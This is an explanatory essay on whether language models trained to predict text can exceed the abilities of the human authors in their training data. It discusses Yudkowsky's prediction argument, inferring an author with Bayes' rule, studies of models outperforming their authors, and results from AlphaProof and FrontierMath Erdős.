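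The argument also doesn't cover conclusions that follow from what the text already contains. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model that has learned the axioms has all the information it needs to prove the theorem and lacks only the computation. Sutton drew a similar distinction when he told Patel that mathematics is a different case because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the physical world "has to be learned". This distinction fits poorly with the paper's list, which includes new theorems among the things that human data can't capture. Human text may contain everything one needs to prove an unproved theorem, even though it doesn't contain the proof.

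### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues against the idea that the prediction task has a limit. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The page's author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor working from left to right gets 8633 first and has to find the factors.

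A little trial and error is enough to factor the product of two small primes. If each prime has 300 digits, the author's computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method would let ordinary computers factor the product in a reasonable time. There are about 1.3 × 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length, so a predictor that can determine only the length of the first prime has a loss of roughly 680 nats on that prime. It can then find the second prime by dividing the product by the first.

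All of those 680 nats are excess loss, not entropy, because the product determines both primes (if the list always gives the smaller one first). A predictor with exactly the author's ability would have this excess loss on every line and could remove it only by learning to do something the author can't.

Yudkowsky uses the example of factoring large numbers to show that a predictor may need more ability than the author of the text, though he doesn't expect a language model to factor them. More ordinary text has the same property. To write the results section of a scientific paper, researchers only have to run an experiment and write down what it found, but a predictor has to anticipate the result. The same is true of news reports. In such passages, predicting what a person will say amounts to predicting what happened, so Sutton's contrast between the two doesn't hold.

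Yudkowsky also argues that someone who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes could imitate you convincingly, mistakes included, without being equally error-prone. A model can therefore have learned more than its output shows. For example, if a poor speller wrote the prompt, an exact predictor will misspell words that it spells correctly elsewhere.

The task claim is therefore wrong, and even Yudkowsky's critics accept that the ability needed to predict text isn't capped at the human level. They object to his other claim, that a language model's task is harder than "being an actual human". Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that people also predict what their senses will show them, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which requires predicting the combined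 results of a vast number of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, we can't use their difficulty to predict which system will become more capable.

In later reviews of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader complained that the post's arguments don't fully support its title. Another defended the narrower claim that further improvement still lowers a network's loss after it reaches human ability. Yudkowsky's examples do establish that claim.

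### What a network learns from a hard task

Rewarding an improvement doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard. But a trained program could still win only a third of its games, which is no better than choosing moves at random.

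The list of primes shows why this can happen. Training changes the network's weights a little at a time, in directions that lower the loss. The network can learn to factor small products gradually. It can first learn that even numbers are divisible by 2, then that numbers ending in 5 are divisible by 5, and each step lowers the loss. For a product of two 300-digit primes, a half-learned method finds no factors and doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't reinforce it.

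Kulveit adds that any real system has limited computing power and will use it where it helps most. The same person might make both random slips and systematic errors, and only the systematic errors are much worth trying to predict. He thinks the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process behind it. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, getting 26 for 52 − 38. A network can learn this faulty rule and predict the pupil's wrong answers. It also needs the correct rule to predict other pupils' answers, so learning the faulty rule adds to its knowledge of arithmetic without replacing any of it.

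Christiano agrees that, in the limit, a predictor would become much smarter than a person. He is less sure how real models get their most useful abilities. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. Direct forecasts can draw on tacit knowledge that people lack, but imitating human reasoning seems to him more useful for most economically valuable work. He expects AI to transform the economy long before it approaches perfect prediction, so he thinks theory can't settle which source of ability matters more.

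There is some direct evidence that networks learn methods that the people who wrote their training text never used. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents features of the problem as spirals in a six-dimensional space and rotates them in a way that amounts to multiplying or comparing numbers. People don't work out line breaks this way when they type. But this is a small skill, and it doesn't show that training on prediction leads to new methods for problems that people find hard.

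A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues more generally, against Sutton, that a system that only reduces its prediction errors still has to compress its data, and will learn powerful abstractions to do so. This is plausible, but it leaves open how powerful the abstractions will be.

Nothing in this debate shows that learning stops at the human level. Models passed that level years ago at prediction, the one skill that pretraining improves directly, as the Redwood guessing games showed. It is harder to know how much of a model's other ability exceeds that of the people who wrote its training text, because a model that predicts well may still write like them.

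### Which author is the model imitating?

Proposition 1 assumes that every author is equally likely to have written any given context. Real text contains clues about who wrote it, and an exact predictor uses them.

Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, answer questions on a website and write equally often. Ada is right 95% of the time and cites a source in 60% of her answers. Ben is right 55% of the time and cites a source in 10% of his. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Ada wrote a page that opens with a sourced answer is

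P(Ada | source) = 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

The next answer is then right with probability 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 55%, or 89%. The table gives the results for other openings, assuming that each writer's answers are independent of one another.

| What the page shows so far | Chance that Ada wrote it | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| One answer with a source | 86% | 89% |
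| Two answers with sources | 97% | 94% |
| One wrong answer | 10% | 59% |
| Three wrong answers | 0.1% | 55% |

The model gives the average of the two writers only when the prompt gives no evidence of which one is writing. After two sourced answers, it is nearly as reliable as Ada, even at temperature 1. A base model can therefore do much better than the average author if the prompt looks like the work of a good one. In this example, though, it can't do better than Ada, because even assigning a 100% probability to her being the author would only make it match her.

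The same inference makes a model continue weak writing with more weak writing. If a base model is given an essay full of errors, the next paragraph will probably contain errors too, and a model with a lower loss will imitate the errors more closely. The model's own mistakes have the same effect. If it starts with an empty page and gets the first answer wrong, its chance of getting the next one right drops from 75% to 59%, because the page now looks like Ben's.

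Without a prompt, an exact model writes half its pages like Ada and half like Ben, and 75% of all its answers are right. Inferring the author lets a user choose whom the model will imitate, provided the prompt contains clues that separate good authors from bad ones, but it doesn't raise this average. A confident tone would be a poor clue if Ben were as confident as Ada.

### Knowledge from more than one author

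A model can also combine the strengths of authors who are good at different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, the source of the experiment with invented facts in the chess section, Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from: denoising, selection and generalization. Denoising is the effect of sampling at low temperature, which acts as a vote among authors and removes mistakes they don't share.

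Selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 40% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 65%. If each wrote 90% of the training texts in their own field and the other wrote the rest, an exact model would get 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, which is better than either author, even without lowering the temperature.

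The gain disappears if each of them wrote half the texts on each subject, since the model then gets 65% as well. If each wrote only 30% of the texts on their own subject, the model falls to 55%, below both of them. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can beat two authors, a and b, by selection only if

average over x of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

where r(a, x) is the average reward that author a earns in context x, and g(a | x) is the chance that a wrote it. The first bracket shows how much better a is in this context, and the second how much likelier a is to write there. In the example with 90%, each subject contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects, no mixture of the two could beat the lawyer, even if the average were positive.

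To test this, the researchers divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. The chance that an expert wrote down a given fact was

αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that area. At α = 1, experts never wrote about areas where they knew nothing. At α = 0.8, they wrote down 20% of the facts they came to in such areas. With enough experts the model answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and its accuracy rose with α. This is probably not the effect of selection alone. The experts seem to have received their false beliefs separately and at random, and the researchers used greedy decoding, so the vote would have helped too.

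Generalization is the hardest of the three because no writer in the training data knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a novel, and another knows where that novelist was born. Neither alone can say where the novel's author was born, but a model that has learned both facts might.

Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same expert, to teach the model what questions that combine two facts look like. They then tested the model on pairs of facts that no single expert knew.

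| Training or prompting | Correct answers to questions that join two experts' facts |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple statistics | 20% |
| All 80,000 joined examples | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts also phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so when it failed to join two of them, it had usually learned both. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, but the experts knew only a limited number of such pairs. Writing out the intermediate step helped most, because once the novelist's name is on the page, the model has to recall only one more fact, which some expert knew.

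These experiments show that a model's output can be better than that of the best author in its training data. They used fictional facts and simple sentences, and the researchers ask for tests in more realistic settings. The researchers also point out that their three categories leave out the discovery of new skills, which is what Silver and Sutton care about most.

### Asking for someone better than any author

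If a prompt can make a model write like a good author, perhaps it can make the model write better than any author in the data. The comments under Yudkowsky's post include a chess example. A commenter called titotal asked how well a future model would play if it learned only from human games, and expected the chess program Stockfish to beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games name the winner before the moves, a user can start a new game by stating that White wins, and the model will predict the moves of a winner.

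Bayes' rule shows what this does:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose 70% of players make the same blunder in some position and then win 20% of their games. The other 30% find the right move and win 60%. Among the winners, the share who found the right move is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. For a model trained on these games, lowering the temperature would make the blunder more common, but stating in the prompt that the player won makes the right move more likely than the blunder.

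The formula has the same form as the one for reward training, with the chance of winning in place of exp(r / β). Including results is therefore one way to put a standard of quality in the training text itself. But the chances of winning come from games between people, so the model learns which moves beat human opponents. titotal answered that this is still pattern matching on human games, a limit that doesn't apply to Stockfish.

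In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, disputed the claim that next-token prediction can't surpass human performance. He said you could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, the network could extrapolate from the people it has learned about. He argued that to predict people well, it must learn how their thoughts and characters lead to what they write, and that it could then combine characteristics that no real person has together. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

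A simple case shows how it could. Suppose authors of three levels answer a question on which most people share a misconception.

| Level | Right answer | Shared error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Expert | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| One level higher (extrapolated) | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer when the model imitates any of the real groups. If the model has learned the trend across those groups and can extend it by one level, the right answer becomes the most likely. This method can succeed where a vote fails because it uses the difference between groups.

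Extrapolating from less expert to more expert authors works only if the more expert ones are closer to the truth, and sometimes they aren't. In the mid-18th century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, while most people had never heard of it. A network that extended the trend from laypeople to chemists would have predicted an even firmer belief in phlogiston. Extrapolation also doesn't help where no group knows more than another. For example, a wiser person could be right more often about a coin hidden under a cup only by looking, and the text doesn't record what they would see.

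The loss doesn't reward this kind of extrapolation either. Suppose a prompt says that the wisest person who ever lived wrote the following essay. Admirers, novelists and satirists write sentences like that, so an exact predictor continues as one of them would. The model can extrapolate only on prompts unlike anything in the training data, and a low loss doesn't determine what it will do with those prompts.

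Sutskever offered no experiment, and the closest evidence from chess is discouraging. Without looking ahead, Allie was much weaker than the 2,500-rated players it was imitating, even with greedy decoding. If a network falls short of strong players it has seen, asking it to imitate a player stronger than any in its data probably won't help much. But Allie is a small model of one game, so larger language models might do better.

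Sutskever sounded less confident about generalization in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that current models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data, knows less than the model but understands what they know more deeply. His earlier argument was about a network good enough to extrapolate, so the two views are compatible, but the later one suggests that such a network doesn't exist yet.

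### Systems that began as predictors

One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the ability of a purely predictive model an academic question, because companies now add so much other training. Users have more reason to care how far a system can get when it is trained first on prediction and then with rewards.

Silver and Sutton think the answer depends on where the rewards come from. If people judge a system's suggestion before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover a strategy that those people undervalue. They think such judgments lead to an "impenetrable ceiling" and that rewards based on measured consequences do not. For example, a judge can read a cake recipe and guess whether it will work, but someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted.

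Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs. During reinforcement learning, it generated 100 million more, using a program to check whether they were correct. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton nevertheless doubts that language models are the right place to start. When Patel suggested that imitation could give a system reasonable first attempts, which experience would then improve, Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. But he said that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge, and then methods that learn from experience overtake them. He is forecasting from the history of AI, and he called his explanation for the pattern speculation.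 More recently, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports him as saying that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Unsolved problems are a stronger test than the Olympiad, whose problems all have known solutions. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and some were among the first open problems in mathematics that AI solved (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To test models systematically, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of the 652 that were still open, based on interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the test, gives a model one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

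Of the five systems in the first evaluation, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, or 3%. Although that percentage is low, a mathematician who solved two of these problems in a week would have done something nobody else had managed. Epoch AI's running list has since grown to 17 solved problems, including solutions by both people and AI.

An earlier mistake shows why such claims need checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had actually found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean can't prevent this kind of error, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Bloom selected the 68 problems himself, and the published cutoff dates for the models' training data are earlier than any known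 solution. An overlooked old paper could still explain a solution, but that is much less likely than it was in 2025.

Before this test, OpenAI had also claimed that Astra had produced ten results on open problems. None had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported on them in August, but Bloom called them "big news". He ranked them above a geometry counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found in May and that he had helped to verify.

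Astra is far from a pure predictor. It almost certainly had extensive reward training, and OpenAI describes it as a family of models that coordinates several agents on long tasks. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he cited posts on Twitter. Astra's results are evidence that systems that began as predictors aren't limited to the human average, at least in mathematics, but they can't show what the same network could have done after pretraining alone.

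They may still be evidence about pretraining, depending on what reward training does. If it mostly makes rare solutions common, as Yue and colleagues concluded from their experiments, the base model must already have given some probability to the steps of a proof that no author had written. If it teaches new reasoning, pretraining contributed less. Nobody has published results from giving Astra's base model many attempts at the same problems, which would distinguish these explanations.

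Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training with rewards, because a program can check an answer within minutes, without an experiment. Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. If he is right, rewards for proofs will improve a model's proofs much more than its medical advice, and better medical advice will require rewards based on patients' outcomes.
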